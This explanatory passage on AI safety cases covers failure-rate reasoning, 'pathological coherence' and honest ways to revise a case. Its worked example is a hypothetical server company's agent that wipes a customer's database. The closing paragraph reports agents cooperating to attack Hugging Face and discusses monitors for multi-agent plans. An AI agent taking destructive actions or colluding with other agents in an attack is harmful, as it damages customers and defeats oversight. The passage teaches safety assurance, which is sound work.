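A later failure is much less surprising. If the true rate is exactly one in 10,000, the agent has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in its first 10,000 jobs. Koopman and Kane make a similar point about a fleet of cars that is allowed one incident per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be within that limit, so the operator has to check whether incidents across the whole fleet exceed it.

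A single failure can refute some claims, because it cannot be explained as bad luck. For example, if a developer claims that an AI system cannot carry out a certain kind of attack, one confirmed success under the stated conditions shows that the claim is false.

### Safety cases that nothing can refute

A developer can defend almost any safety case against bad news by reinterpreting it. Barrett and colleagues call the result "pathological coherence", meaning that the parts of the case fit together well only because the developer has excluded or explained away whatever didn't fit. The table applies some of their warning signs of this to the server company after its agent wipes a customer's database while moving it to a new server.

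| Warning sign | What the company might do | An honest revision |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the system boundary | Declare that moving databases was never part of the system, while customers continue to use the agent for it | Block the agent from moving databases, then narrow the claim |
| Absorbing every anomaly | Blame the customer's unusual settings | Find out how many customers have such settings, and test the agent with them |
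| Admitting a doubt locally and ignoring it overall | Add the incident to an appendix and leave the top-level claim unchanged | Work out what the incident does to the estimated failure rate |
| Smoothing away dissent | Report that "the team" is satisfied | Include the objection of the engineer who isn't |

A company can honestly narrow a claim if it restricts the deployment to match. When RobotCorp, the invented robotics firm, could not justify wider use of its coding agent, it narrowed its claim and limited the agent to product developers. If a company changes only the wording of the claim, its customers face the same danger as before.

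Explaining anomalies one at a time can hide a pattern. Suppose the agent damages five customers' servers in its first 10,000 jobs, and the company finds a plausible special cause for each. At the claimed rate, about one such failure would be expected. If failures are independent, the chance of five or more is about one in 270. The claimed rate is therefore probably wrong even if all five explanations are correct, because failures with special causes still count toward it.

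A safety case can list many defeaters and still be dishonest. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters. For instance, a developer could list 20 doubts that are easy to answer and leave out a hard one. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the reason for raising each doubt, the reason for dismissing it and the assumptions behind the dismissal. If a developer dismissed a doubt about deleted files because its monitor caught the deletions, engineers could see from this record that they should reopen the doubt when the supplier changes the monitor.

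An honest revision should also contain a claim that future incidents could refute. After the database incident, the company might claim that a new check prevents the agent from deleting any database without a verified copy. One deletion without a verified copy would refute this. If the company instead concludes that the agent is safe "when customers use it properly", and decides what counts as proper use after each incident, no future accident could count against that conclusion.

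Barrett and colleagues use the word "rupture" for a discovery so unexpected that people have to reconsider the framework behind a safety case, including its assumptions and evidence. The discovery that agents had cooperated to attack Hugging Face in July 2026 may have been a rupture for any safety case that modelled agents one at a time. Such a case would need new threat models, tests with many agents at once and monitors that can follow a plan spread across hundreds of agents, because just adding "agents may cooperate" to its list of residual doubts would not repair it.
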